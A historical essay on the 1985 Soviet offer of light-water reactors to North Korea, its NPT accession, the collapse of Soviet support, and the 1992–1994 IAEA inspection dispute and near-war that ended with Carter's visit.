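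Accepting inspectors at the new plant was a much smaller concession than joining the NPT, which would also give inspectors access to the Yongbyon reactor, then almost ready to start. The Hungarian report does not mention the treaty.

### Accession and signature

Kang Song-san, the North Korean premier, was due in Moscow in the spring of 1985 to settle the remaining terms, but the two governments did not sign until December. Several things may have caused the delay. Chernenko died on 10 March, the day after the date on the Hungarian report, and Mikhail Gorbachev succeeded him. The two sides still had to agree on an interest rate. They may also have been arguing about the NPT, though no available document shows this.

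North Korea's need for energy became more urgent that autumn, when the larger of its two supertankers sank in the Persian Gulf. The country could import Chinese crude oil instead, but only one of its refineries could process it.

According to Mansourov (1995), North Korea deposited its accession to the treaty in Moscow on 12 December, and Kang and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, signed the reactor agreement on the 26th. Szalontai gives the usual date for the agreement, the 25th.

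The Soviets publicised the reactor agreement. The shot list for Net-Film's *The USSR-DPRK (Democratic People's Republic of Korea)* (1986), a Soviet newsreel, describes Ryzhkov and Kang signing documents on the plant and other economic co-operation in the Grand Kremlin Palace. North Korea refused to acknowledge publicly that it had joined the NPT, but the trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* reported both the accession and the reactor deal on 2 January 1986.

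The CIA took North Korea's silence as a sign of reluctance. It thought the country had joined because its need for energy outweighed its wish to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Embarrassment may also have contributed to the silence, since North Korea had opposed the treaty for years and China still rejected it.

In August 1983, Bulgarian diplomats urged North Korea to join the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests. North Korean officials replied that there was no basis for joining while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea. Those weapons were still there in December 1985, so publicly announcing entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have raised the question of what had changed.

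### How many reactors, and of what type

Sources disagree about what Moscow promised, partly because one power plant can contain several reactors. The Embassy of Hungary in North Korea refers to a single plant and "the reactor", while the CIA says "at least one" plant. Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010), writing for the International Peace Institute, say two reactors, as does Bullychev. Mansourov and Radchenko say four.

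A single reactor is unlikely. The Hungarian report also mentions "blocks", the usual term for the separate generating units of a Soviet plant, and a report on talks in 1988 refers to the plant's "first block". The 1985 report adds that a plant of similar capacity in Cuba made the design work easier. Szalontai describes the Cuban project as two 440-megawatt reactors. (The Hungarian report says the Cubans' plant was already built, but construction had started only in 1983.)

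Two is therefore the best-supported number of reactors for the plant that the planners discussed in February 1985. The December agreement may still have covered four. Mansourov, citing the *Nucleonics Week* report published a week after the signing, gives a total of 1,760 megawatts. He labels this as heat, but it is the electrical output of four 440-megawatt units. The project may have grown during the year, or the agreement may have allowed for a second pair later. Mansourov also lists three proposed reactors of a different size at Sinpo, on the east coast, so the plans evidently kept changing.

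There is less doubt about the type of reactor. Mansourov and Bullychev both name the VVER, the Soviet light-water design that Moscow built in Eastern Europe and that was also the model for the Cuban plant. Radchenko, citing a book by the journalist Don Oberdorfer, says the reactors were of the kind used at Chernobyl, but this is probably a mistake. A graphite-moderated reactor like Chernobyl's would have been a strange choice for a supplier worried about a North Korean bomb.

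### Whether membership was the price

Most accounts say that Moscow would supply the reactors only if North Korea joined the treaty. Mansourov and Radchenko state this as fact, while Carrel-Billiard and Wing add the word "apparently". The CIA wrote that it "expect[ed]" accession had been a condition, which seems to be an inference from the timing.

These four sources provide less support than they seem to. Mansourov worked at the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang, but only from 1987, and his note on the deal cites *Nucleonics Week*. Radchenko again relies on Oberdorfer. None of them quotes a Soviet document that sets out the condition.

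Szalontai disagrees with the usual account because Moscow seems to have approved the project, formally or informally, well before December 1985. The planners in February were already working from an earlier agreement. He concludes that joining the NPT was not a precondition for Moscow's change of attitude. He still thinks the Soviets pressed North Korea to join, partly to avoid criticism for giving advanced technology to a country outside the treaty. They also knew they could not control Kim politically and wanted international agreements to constrain him.

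Szalontai is convincing about when Moscow changed its mind. Kim's remarks to Honecker fit Szalontai's account, although they show only what Kim claimed. But Moscow could have added conditions to its 1984 offer before the signing. The preliminary agreement left the interest rate undecided, and it could have left treaty membership undecided too.

His evidence for the wish to constrain Kim is weaker. He cites two Hungarian documents from 1983, neither of which concerns the NPT. One is the report on the Bulgarian approach about nuclear tests. The other records a North Korean request for co-operation in space research, which the Soviets said was possible only if North Korea joined the relevant international agreement. That reply actually supports the idea that Moscow made NPT membership a condition, since it shows that the Soviets had set a similar condition in another field two years earlier.

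The most likely explanation combines the two accounts. Moscow offered the plant because it wanted a better relationship with North Korea, then withheld its signature until North Korea joined the NPT. This would explain both the early agreement and the gap of only two weeks in December. It also fits the CIA's observation that the Soviets strictly enforced non-proliferation rules on their customers in the developing world. Cuba had been an exception, but it was a more dependable ally. Soviet records of the 1985 negotiations could prove this explanation wrong.

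The lesson the deal offers about inducements depends on how much the Soviet condition influenced North Korea's decision to join. If North Korea joined mainly to get the reactors, it had reason to feel cheated when they did not arrive. The timing of the exchange was also badly matched, since North Korea could accede to the treaty in a day but the plant would take more than a decade to build. However, North Korea had not yet given up much, because it still had to sign a safeguards agreement. Either side could respond to the other's delay, Moscow by halting construction and North Korea by stalling on inspections.

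If pressure mattered more, North Korea joined because the Soviet Union, which supplied its fighter jets and might lend it $2 billion, wanted it to. In that case, its membership depended on its whole relationship with Moscow and might not have survived a break between them, even if the Soviets had finished the reactors. Moscow could also push only so hard, since it might have lost the intelligence flights in a quarrel over the treaty.

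American analysts were cautiously optimistic. They warned that nothing could guarantee against a determined effort to build a bomb, but the CIA expected nuclear co-operation to increase Soviet and international controls over "a suspect nuclear program". Much of that control depended on the Soviets building the plant, because until then they would have no fuel deliveries to withhold and no engineers supervising its operation.

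## How the Soviet reactors failed to arrive, 1986–1993

Soviet engineers surveyed sites for the power station agreed in 1985 but got no further. The Soviet Union recognised South Korea and stopped trading with the North on credit before it dissolved, and by 1993 Russia had suspended the project it inherited. North Korea's duty to accept inspections remained in force throughout, but it had been in breach of that duty since 1987, three years before Moscow recognised South Korea. Neither side, then, fully kept its part of the bargain.

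### A missing site and two missed deadlines

The partnership began warmly. In January 1986 Eduard Shevardnadze became the first Soviet foreign minister to visit North Korea. His aide Stepanov-Mamaladze (1986) noted in *Diary of Teimuraz Stepanov-Mamaladze* that Kim Yong-nam, the North Korean foreign minister, called South Korea an American nuclear arsenal and asked Moscow to boycott the 1988 Seoul Olympics, or at least to delay announcing that it would take part.

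Feasibility studies for the plant began at Sinpo in 1987, according to Joo's *DPRK-Russian Rapprochement and Its Implications for Korean Security* (2000). Bullychev says that the geologists found few suitable sites for a light-water reactor in North Korea, and that Sinpo was the best of them, though not ideal.

The two governments argued about the delay at a meeting of their joint economic commission in April and May 1988. The Embassy of Hungary in North Korea reported that the North Koreans wanted the first block running by 1993. The Soviets replied that North Korea was to blame for the continuing search for a site, and that they would not bend geological and safety rules. The two sides recorded their disagreement in the protocol. Even so, the Soviets called the session the most realistic so far.

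North Korea still wanted the plant built within five years, as it had in 1985. Soviet experts had estimated 10 to 12 years, so even if construction had started in 1988, the plant would have opened between 1998 and 2000. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 must have made them less willing to hurry. So the reactors were going to be far behind North Korea's schedule whatever happened in Soviet politics.

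North Korea was also late, missing the June 1987 deadline for a safeguards agreement. Radchenko says it then got another eighteen months, which would have run out in December 1988, but it missed that deadline too. By then American satellites had photographed suspicious buildings at Yongbyon. North Korea responded to the growing pressure by insisting that inspectors also visit US bases in South Korea.

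Radchenko thinks this was "not an unreasonable demand", because the United States kept nuclear bombs at those bases. Washington refused to connect the two subjects. In July 1991, President George H. W. Bush told South Korea's president, Roh Tae-woo, that the "big thing" was not to link the American presence with "the illegal things they are doing". Bush had the better legal case, since the NPT does not make inspections conditional on what other states deploy. But North Korea had complained about those weapons for years and had little else to bargain with.

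### Moscow recognises Seoul

The Soviet Union mattered much more to North Korea as a partner than North Korea did to it. In the 1970s and 1980s it accounted for up to half of the North's foreign trade, according to *Russia-North Korea Economic Ties* (Lukin and Zakharova, 2017). Much of this trade was aid in practice. *North Korea's Relations with Russia* (Weathersby, 2025) puts Soviet deliveries in the late 1980s at $1.9 billion a year, for which North Korea paid less than $0.9 billion.

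South Korea, by contrast, had money to lend and wanted diplomatic recognition from the communist states. In September 1988 Hungary agreed, with Soviet approval, to exchange missions with it in return for $625 million in loans. Soviet athletes went to the Seoul Olympics that month, and Gorbachev spoke publicly of economic ties with the South.

Moscow repeatedly told North Korea that it would go no further with South Korea. Kapto (1996), in *Excerpts from Recollections by the Former Soviet Ambassador in North Korea*, lists the promises that North Korea later cited against it. Gorbachev had said in October 1986 that the Soviet position on South Korea would change "under no circumstances". Shevardnadze had given "a Communist's word" that there would be no diplomatic relations. Kapto dates Shevardnadze's promise to December 1986, but Weathersby places it after the Olympics. The later date is more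 likely, because by then North Korea had a reason to demand such a promise.

By early 1990 the Soviet budget deficit had reached 12 per cent of GDP. In May Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Dobrynin went to Seoul to ask about a loan, and Roh talked of billions if Moscow established full relations. Gorbachev and Roh met in a San Francisco hotel on 4 June. Roh told reporters that the direct road to Pyongyang was blocked, so he would go by way of Moscow and Beijing. To Kim Il Sung, who had just watched East Germany vote out its communists, this sounded like a plan for South Korea to absorb his country in the same way.

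### The threat of September 1990

Shevardnadze flew to Pyongyang on 2 September 1990 to explain the decision. Officially he was there to consult, but his government had already decided, and Kapto, the Soviet ambassador, describes "a real explosion" when the North Koreans realised this. Kim Yong-nam broke off the talks several times to get instructions from Kim Il Sung, who refused to see Shevardnadze. Shevardnadze said he would have left the job to the ambassador if he had known how the North Koreans would receive him. He went home early, by way of Japan.

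On the second day Kim Yong-nam read out a memorandum. He said that the 1961 alliance treaty obliged the two countries to consult on important international questions, but that Moscow had not consulted North Korea before opening up to the South in 1988 or before the San Francisco meeting. Recognition of Seoul, he argued, would therefore cancel the alliance, and North Korea would have to look after itself. It would need to develop nuclear weapons to counter the American ones in the South, and would then "have to depart" from the NPT.

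At the same meeting, the foreign minister also threatened that North Korea might recognise Soviet republics that were declaring themselves sovereign, and might back Japan's claim to islands the Soviet Union had held since 1945, so it is hard to tell how much of the memorandum was policy and how much was anger. The same month, Kim Il Sung told a visiting Japanese politician, Shin Kanemaru, that his country was neither able nor willing to make nuclear weapons. But the link between NPT membership and the alliance was new. North Korea had joined the treaty in 1985 under the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and it now said its membership depended on that protection.

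According to Weathersby, the threats so offended Shevardnadze that he accepted a South Korean request to bring recognition forward to 30 September. North Korea's party newspaper wrote that Moscow had sold the dignity of a socialist power for $2.3 billion. The eventual price was $3 billion, made up of $1 billion in cash, $1.5 billion in loans and $500 million in capital goods.

### The end of credit

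In November 1990 the Soviet Union and North Korea signed an agreement to trade in hard currency at world prices. Youn-Suk Kim (2002), in *Economic-political layout for science & technology collaboration with DPRK*, calls this a crushing blow to the North's economy. Until then North Korea had run up long-term debts to Moscow, and it had little convertible currency to pay with instead.

Weathersby presents the new terms as Soviet retaliation for the September threats. Retaliation may explain why they came so quickly, but the Soviet Union could not have kept subsidising North Korea for much longer. Georgii Kunadze, who ran Russia's Asian diplomacy from 1991, gave Radchenko a simpler explanation: the North Koreans had no money, Moscow could no longer afford to give credit, and North Korea would not even discuss its debts.

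By 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia had fallen to 10 per cent of their average for 1987–90. China made up part of the loss. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* says China supplied about 75 per cent of North Korea's oil and 72 per cent of its food imports that year. But Chinese trade with the North fell by 30 per cent in 1994.

A famine followed, killing between 600,000 and a million people by Noland and Haggard's estimate, which Weathersby cites. Weathersby calls the loss of Soviet-bloc imports its proximate cause. Noland and Haggard are more critical of the government. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), they point out that food production was visibly declining years before the 1995 floods, and that the government could have bought food commercially or asked for help much sooner.

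Surprisingly, the reactor project survived all this on paper. Joo reports that in 1991 Moscow agreed to supply three 660-megawatt light-water reactors worth $4 billion. Their combined output of 1,980 megawatts would have nearly matched that of the two reactors KEDO later promised. In 1985 the Soviets had discussed lending half the cost of the plant. Without credit, North Korea had no realistic way to take up the offer, because the price was nearly twice its entire foreign trade in 1994, which came to $2.1 billion.

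Gorbachev tried to limit the damage. Early in 1991 he sent Kim a conciliatory letter, and in April he approved a policy paper that allowed some military aid to continue as long as the weapons were defensive. (This is hard to reconcile with Weathersby's account, in which the Soviet Union abruptly ended arms deliveries in return for South Korean money. Joo says that only offensive weapons stopped.) But in April Moscow also warned North Korea that it might lose the fuel for its Soviet-built research reactor if it did not sign a safeguards agreement.

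### Kunadze's ultimatum

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. North Korea promptly supported them, but the coup collapsed in three days. Power passed to Boris Yeltsin's Russian republic, whose foreign ministry began to take over from the Soviet one. On 11 September a counsellor from the North Korean embassy visited the Russian ministry and asked for meetings with Yeltsin and his foreign minister.

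On 20 September Kunadze, by then Russia's deputy foreign minister, summoned the North Korean ambassador, Son Seong-pil. According to Kunadze's own record of the conversation, which Radchenko translates, he first congratulated North Korea on joining the United Nations and predicted that Russia would soon be its main partner. He then complained about undelivered goods and a debt approaching 3 billion roubles, and said that every NPT member had to accept safeguards without preconditions. He warned that if North Korea delayed further, Russia might reduce or end its help with the power station, its supply of MiG-29 fighters and, later, its supply of fuel, which Radchenko takes to mean oil.

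Son replied that safeguards were a matter for North Korea and the IAEA and should not affect relations with Russia. He said his country would sign if the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against it. Kunadze told him that the best guarantee of that was the 1961 alliance treaty, though North Korea had declared the treaty dead a year earlier. Fourteen months later, Yeltsin said in Seoul that Russia would not honour its promise of military aid. Son's last word on the subject was that North Korea intended to move towards signing "if the international pressure ceases".

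Money was one reason for Russia's firmness. In November Kunadze advised the speaker of the Russian parliament to say on an upcoming visit to Seoul that Russia was ready to end military and nuclear co-operation with the North. South Korea had suspended its loans when the Soviet Union fell apart. In March 1992 Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, went to Seoul with further assurances about the North and persuaded South Korea to release the loans.

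### Why North Korea signed

North Korea signed its safeguards agreement on 30 January 1992, four months after Kunadze's warning. Several of its complaints had been dealt with in the meantime.

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-based tactical nuclear weapons from around the world. The Federation of American Scientists (1991) reported that within a week it was clear the withdrawal would cover all American nuclear arms in South Korea, including bombs carried by aircraft. In November Roh renounced nuclear weapons for the South. South Korea also cancelled the next Team Spirit, a large annual exercise with American forces that the North regarded as a rehearsal for invasion. In January 1992 American and North Korean officials held a formal meeting in New York, something Kim had wanted for years.

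The two Koreas were also negotiating directly. Their prime ministers had been meeting since September 1990 (Mimura, 2016), and in December 1991 they concluded an agreement on reconciliation and non-aggression. At the end of that month the two governments agreed on a joint declaration on denuclearisation. Each promised not to test, make, possess, store, deploy or use nuclear weapons, and not to have facilities for reprocessing used fuel or enriching uranium.

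The second promise went well beyond the NPT, which lets members do both under inspection. It also covered the Radiochemical Laboratory, North Korea's unfinished reprocessing plant. If North Korea had kept this promise, it could not have got bomb material from its own reactors or uranium. But the declaration's inspection terms were weak. The two Koreas were to inspect each other only at sites both had agreed on, so either could block a visit. Radchenko says the December agreements withered during 1992, when a presidential election made dealing with the North politically risky in Seoul.

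Historians differ on whether pressure or concessions led North Korea to sign the safeguards agreement. Joo says it gave in to mounting international pressure. Radchenko credits American and South Korean flexibility, and he has the better evidence. On 9 October 1991 Son told a Soviet official that the safeguards question was closely tied to the withdrawal of American weapons and that his government would watch how Bush carried it out. Moscow had been threatening North Korea since at least April without result, but North Korea signed soon after the American announcement. Kunadze's threats in September were more severe than the earlier ones, though, and may have helped, even if Son, as an ambassador, was unlikely to admit it.

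### The sanctions of 1993

The signature did little to improve relations with Russia. In February 1992 specialists at the Institute of the Far East in Moscow recommended that Russia "stand on two legs" in Korea. They wanted Yeltsin to stop in Pyongyang on his way to Seoul, and wanted North Korea to repay its debts in goods. That November Yeltsin went only to Seoul, where he said the military article of the alliance treaty should be removed. Kunadze travelled to Pyongyang in January 1993 to explain that Russia would help only if someone attacked North Korea, and would judge for itself whether this had happened.

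As official co-operation shrank, North Korea could still look for Russian expertise privately. In December 1992 Russian security agents stopped 36 nuclear and missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for Pyongyang. According to Joo, North Korea had offered them $1,500 to $3,000 a month.

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after a dispute with inspectors over what it had declared. Yeltsin responded with a decree on 19 April that suspended all nuclear co-operation until North Korea reversed its decision. The decree stopped work on the power station, fuel supplies for the research reactor, staff training and exchanges of specialists. North Korea expressed regret only in general terms.

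That June Kunadze sent parliament an estimate, which Radchenko reproduces, of what the sanctions would cost Russia. Russia would lose $185,000 in fuel sales and $15,000 for servicing a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. It could also expect North Korea to keep refusing to pay the $1.75 million it owed for the power station's site survey. Joo puts the unpaid work at $1.7 million to $4.7 million and says the fieldwork was almost complete. Eight years after the agreement, this survey was the main thing North Korea had received under it. Bullychev says KEDO later used the results for its own reactors, and that neither side ever renounced the 1985 agreement.

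### Did Moscow throw away its influence?

Radchenko calls the early 1990s a "squandered opportunity". He argues that Kim was willing to accept inspections in return for concessions that included talks with Washington and some reassurance about his security. In his view, Russia could have helped Kim get these, but it made demands, offered nothing and let its contacts lapse, so it had no part in settling the crisis that came in 1993. Radchenko accepts that trade between the two countries was bound to collapse, but argues that ending the political dialogue "was entirely a matter of choice".

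The documents support much of this. North Korea kept asking for meetings after the coup, and its ambassador's replies were milder than Kunadze later remembered. Following the experts' advice of February 1992 would have cost very little. In his letter of June 1993, Kunadze counted lost sales down to the last $15,000 but did not mention lost influence.

It is much less clear that a friendlier Russia could have stopped North Korea from building a bomb. North Korea started its plutonium-producing reactor in 1986 and began building the reprocessing plant about a year later. Relations with Moscow were at their best in those years, and Soviet military aid was five times what it had been in the first half of the decade. Kim still did not sign a safeguards agreement in 1987 or 1988. If Moscow could not get inspectors into Yongbyon while it was supplying fighters and oil on credit, it is hard to see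 how it could have done so later through dialogue alone.

Soviet intelligence also thought the weapons work was well advanced before the break. In February 1990, four months before Gorbachev met Roh, the KGB told the party leadership that North Korea had finished developing its first nuclear device. The report, which a Russian newspaper published in 1992, was probably wrong about the device, and Kozyrev dismissed it as "worthless". Kunadze wrote in a letter of June 1993 that the ministry had no information that North Korea possessed nuclear weapons, but he cited a Russian intelligence finding that the country had been running a military nuclear programme for a relatively long time.

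Radchenko also considers the objection that Russia restored its ties with North Korea in 2000 and North Korea built weapons anyway. He answers that Kim Il Sung had been offering to give up something he did not yet have, while his successors would want far more for a working arsenal. This reasonably explains why their demands would be higher, but it depends on his view that Kim's intention to build the bomb was "not solid and irreversible". The Russian documents do not establish whether that is true. They record what North Korean diplomats asked for in Moscow, and Kim may have wanted both the concessions and the bomb.

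The timing also limits how much blame Kunadze and Yeltsin deserve. North Korea threatened to leave the NPT in September 1990, over Gorbachev's decision to recognise Seoul, and lost its credit two months later. A more patient Russian policy after 1991 might have kept Moscow in the negotiations, where it could have vouched for North Korea's security or offered its own reactors. But that policy could not have restored the alliance Kim had relied on when he joined the treaty.

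## Inspections, the first withdrawal notice and the threat of war, 1992–1994

As Russia lost influence in Pyongyang, the United States and the IAEA took over persuading North Korea to accept inspections. North Korea let inspectors in for the first time in May 1992. They soon found that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted, though they could not tell whether the difference was a few grams or enough for two bombs. During the next two years of argument, North Korea asked the United States for the light-water reactors Moscow had never built, and came close to war with it.

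### What the samples revealed

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its initial report, a list of all its nuclear material and facilities. Until then the agency had officially known only about the Soviet research reactor and its test rig, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). A week later the agency's director general, Hans Blix, toured the sites. His hosts told him that the Radiochemical Laboratory, the reprocessing plant, had run only once, in the spring of 1990, when it separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods from the 5-megawatt reactor. They said they had also extracted a few grams from research reactor fuel in 1975.

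Inspectors tested this account by collecting waste from the plant and wiping surfaces in and around its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Albright describes three ways the results contradicted the declaration.

The best known concerns dates. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which slowly decays into americium-241. Purifying the plutonium removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If a sample contains x grams of americium-241 and y grams of plutonium-241, the number of years since purification is:

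t = (1 / 0.053) × ln((x + y) / y)

If a tenth of the plutonium-241 has decayed, the plutonium is about two years old. Samples from one reprocessing run should all give the same date, but these indicated runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The other two contradictions came from the mix of plutonium isotopes. The waste should have matched the plutonium North Korea presented, but it contained a different share of plutonium-240, so some of the waste probably came from other fuel. The fuel had also stayed in the reactor longer, or been run at higher power, than North Korea claimed, so it would have contained more plutonium.

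North Korea replied that waste from 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the inspectors had not allowed for how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. It supplied few operating records to support this. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for part of the mismatch, but not the glove-box results. Albright raises a better objection to those results, which is that the operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents that could have removed one element more than the other and distorted the dates. But the IAEA found similar inconsistencies on nearby surfaces where nobody had used solvents. The evidence for undeclared reprocessing was therefore strong, but it did not show how much plutonium was missing, because inspectors can use a smear to date a batch but not to measure its size.

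### Grams or kilograms

The inspectors considered two explanations. If North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from the research reactor, the undeclared plutonium came to a few tens of grams at most. If it had secretly replaced fuel in the 5-megawatt reactor, there could be several kilograms.

The second possibility depended on what had happened during the reactor's long shutdown in 1989. The US defense secretary, Les Aspin, said in December 1993 that it had been off for 100 days, but another official later put the figure closer to 70. Albright compared the reactor with similar British ones and calculated that one refuelling machine could have replaced half to two-thirds of the fuel in 70 days, and two machines could have replaced all of it. Nobody outside North Korea knew how many machines the country had at the time.

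That gives between 25 and 50 tonnes of fuel. The isotopes in the samples suggested that each tonne held a little under 0.3 kilograms of plutonium, so the fuel contained 7 to 14 kilograms. Allowing for a 10 per cent loss in reprocessing, North Korea could have recovered 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

This was a worst case, although people often quoted it as the likely figure. Albright warned that such estimates might be high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated North Korea's plutonium. US intelligence agencies concluded that the country more likely than not had one or possibly two weapons. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, recalled in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*, "We didn't know." The range later narrowed only slightly. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* gives a worst case of 8 to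 9 kilograms from the 5-megawatt reactor. American agencies still disagreed about whether the research reactor had added one or two kilograms or at most a few hundred grams.

Mansourov reports a more charitable theory from Russia's foreign intelligence service, which believed that by May 1992 North Korea had already decided to abandon the military part of its programme and was only hiding what it had done before. This would explain why North Korea let inspectors in and then obstructed them. It fits less well with the almost finished second reprocessing line that inspectors found in March 1994.

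### Two waste sites and a special inspection

Reprocessing leaves radioactive waste, so finding the waste would help establish how much fuel North Korea had processed. In autumn 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two places at Yongbyon that were missing from the initial report.

One site was an outdoor store near the research reactor. Early pictures showed a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes, typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied reactors. In later pictures, earth and landscaping covered it. The other site was a building 50 metres long near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Both of its storeys had once been above ground, but somebody had piled earth around the lower one to make it a basement. The photographs also showed trenches between the two sites, which could have held pipes.

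Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, before they saw the photographs, after North Korea invited them to go anywhere they liked. They saw a one-storey military building and had no equipment to detect a basement. When they asked to return and take samples from under the floor, North Korea withdrew its invitation. It said that both places were military sites and that the inspectors were using information obtained by espionage.

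Blix then demanded a special inspection, a procedure in the safeguards agreement for cases where routine inspections are not enough. The IAEA had never tried to use this procedure at an undeclared site. Its board endorsed the demand on 25 February 1993. Albright says North Korea had until 25 March to comply, while Fischer says it had three months. Albright's date fits better with the board's declaration on 1 April that North Korea was in breach of its safeguards agreement.

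On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, objecting to the inspections and to the revival of the Team Spirit exercise. The IAEA board referred North Korea's breach of its safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council, which on 11 May only invited North Korea to comply. China and Pakistan abstained.

### One day before withdrawal

The notice was due to take effect on 12 June. Washington feared that other countries would follow North Korea out of the treaty, and agreed to direct talks in New York. Gallucci's counterpart was Kang Sok-ju, North Korea's first vice foreign minister. Quinones (2008), the American note-taker at the talks, writes in *VOA Note #13* that Kang's method was to stall and hope that the other side would give way as the deadline approached.

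On 11 June another North Korean delegate, Li Yong-ho, suggested that his country "suspend" its withdrawal rather than cancel it, and the Americans accepted. In the joint statement, the two governments agreed to the principle of "assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons". North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary", so it could resume the withdrawal whenever it chose.

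Washington gave up little by making the promise, since Quinones says it gave the same nuclear assurance to every treaty member. Another concession, made privately after the press conference, mattered more to the inspectors. Kang told Gallucci that the North Korean military would block any agreement that mentioned special inspections, and Gallucci promised not to use the term again. North Korea stayed in the treaty and agreed to routine inspection of its declared sites, but inspectors were no closer to entering the two waste stores.

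### The reactor proposal of July 1993

The delegations met again in Geneva in July. After a morning of accusations at the North Korean mission, Kang made what he called a "magnanimous offer". North Korea would meet Washington's demands if the United States ended Team Spirit, normalised relations and built it two light-water reactors. *Kang Sok-ju's Magnanimous Offer* (2008), also by Quinones, describes the Americans joking about the offer outside, out of sight of the press. Few of them knew that Moscow had once promised North Korea the same kind of reactors.

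The idea was older than they thought. *Should the United States Supply Light Water Reactors to Pyongyang?* (Hayes 1993) reports that North Korean officials had shown interest in light water reactors in June 1992, when Blix told them that their reactors were outdated and uneconomic. They had also raised the idea in New York a month before the Geneva talks. The Americans had told them to talk to South Korea, or to Russia, which had already agreed to supply four reactors.

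In Geneva the North Koreans said they had built graphite reactors only because nobody would help them with anything else. This is a reasonable explanation for the small reactor, which they started after twelve years of Soviet refusals. It does not explain the two larger ones, which they began in the mid-1980s, at about the time Moscow was agreeing to supply light-water reactors.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the order of events. North Korea wanted to meet its safeguards obligations step by step as the reactor project advanced, and to open the disputed sites last. The Americans wanted full compliance first. They added that their government did not sell reactors and that North Korea would have to find private finance. In the joint statement of 19 July the United States said only that it was "prepared to support the introduction of LWRs" as part of a final settlement and to explore how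 North Korea could get them.

Even this limited promise was hard to reconcile with American law. According to *A U.S.-Type Light Water Reactor for North Korea?* (Gilinsky and Manning, 1993), statutes barred aid and export credit to communist countries, and a direct sale would need a formal nuclear co-operation agreement, which the president could not waive. The US nuclear regulator would also have to conclude that North Korea would keep the plant under safeguards for decades. Gilinsky and Manning pointed out that it would be much easier for South Korea to supply a reactor based on American technology, and that Seoul might be willing to pay because it could expect to inherit the plant if Korea reunified.

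Some American officials suspected that North Korea had made the proposal because it knew nobody could carry it out. Others thought it was making a demand that would force Washington to lift its trade restrictions. The first theory is hard to believe, because North Korea had been asking for power reactors since 1967. Hayes argues more cautiously that the proposal let North Korea look co-operative while keeping its weapons option open.

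### The fuel rods

No settlement followed. President Kim Young-sam of South Korea insisted that the nuclear talks advance only alongside talks between the two Koreas, and Mansourov blames South Korean reservations for the failure of a near-agreement in February 1994. At Yongbyon, North Korea let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but do little else. Blix reported in December 1993 that such limited access no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

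In April 1994 North Korea shut down the 5-megawatt reactor to refuel it. The reactor held about 7,700 fuel rods, stacked in 812 channels. These rods were the best remaining evidence of whether North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989. North Korea claimed they were the original fuel, which would have been in the reactor since 1986. Replacement rods would have had only five years of irradiation.

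The total amount of plutonium in the rods could not show whether they had been in the reactor since 1986 or only since 1989. Albright estimated the total at 25 kilograms, give or take 8. To produce 25 kilograms, the reactor would have had to run at full power for about 40 per cent of the time since 1986 or about 65 per cent of the time since 1989, and both were believable.

The inspectors therefore wanted a few hundred rods from positions they chose. Fuel in the middle of this type of reactor receives several times as much irradiation as fuel at the edge, so a reading means little without knowing the rod's position. Knowing the positions, the inspectors could have compared the readings with the reactor's claimed history and looked for places where newer fuel had replaced the old.

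On 12 May North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading the fuel. It let inspectors watch, but not select rods. The inspectors refused its offer to let them take samples later from the cooling pond, where the rods would be mixed together. They had expected the unloading to take at least two months, but North Korea worked around the clock with a new machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and removed nearly all the fuel by mid-June. On 2 June Blix told the Security Council that the agency's ability to reconstruct the reactor's history had been "seriously eroded".

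Destroying the evidence also brought North Korea closer to more bombs, because the rods in the pond held enough plutonium for four or five.

### Sanctions, war plans and Carter's visit

The United States broke off talks on 3 June and sought UN sanctions, which it proposed to introduce gradually because China and Japan were reluctant. On 10 June the IAEA suspended its non-medical technical aid to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year. Three days later North Korea left the agency, though not the NPT. It had repeatedly said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

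American commanders expected to win such a war, but with heavy casualties. The journalist Don Oberdorfer later reported that in May they had given President Clinton an estimate of 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. In April the South Korean defence minister, Rhee Byong-tae, had told the US defense secretary, William Perry, that another war would be a hundred times worse than the last, which had caused two million casualties. That would be more people than lived on the peninsula, but the comparison shows how much South Korea's government feared such a war. The National Security Archive (2014), which published the American cable on Rhee and Perry's meeting, says that Perry's greatest fear was a war by miscalculation.

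Clinton's government considered bombing Yongbyon but had reason to fear that military preparations would start a war. On 16 June Clinton decided to send substantial reinforcements to South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. Perry was briefing him on the war plan that day when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang, where he had gone unofficially to talk to Kim Il Sung. Carter said Kim was ready to leave the reactor empty, refrain from reprocessing the fuel and let the inspectors stay. In return, Kim wanted diplomatic recognition, a promise that the United States would not attack, and access to American nuclear power technology.

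On 22 June Clinton announced that North Korea had agreed to a freeze along these lines while talks continued, and he suspended the campaign for sanctions. Kim Il Sung died on 8 July, but his government kept to the freeze and resumed the talks that led to the Agreed Framework in October.

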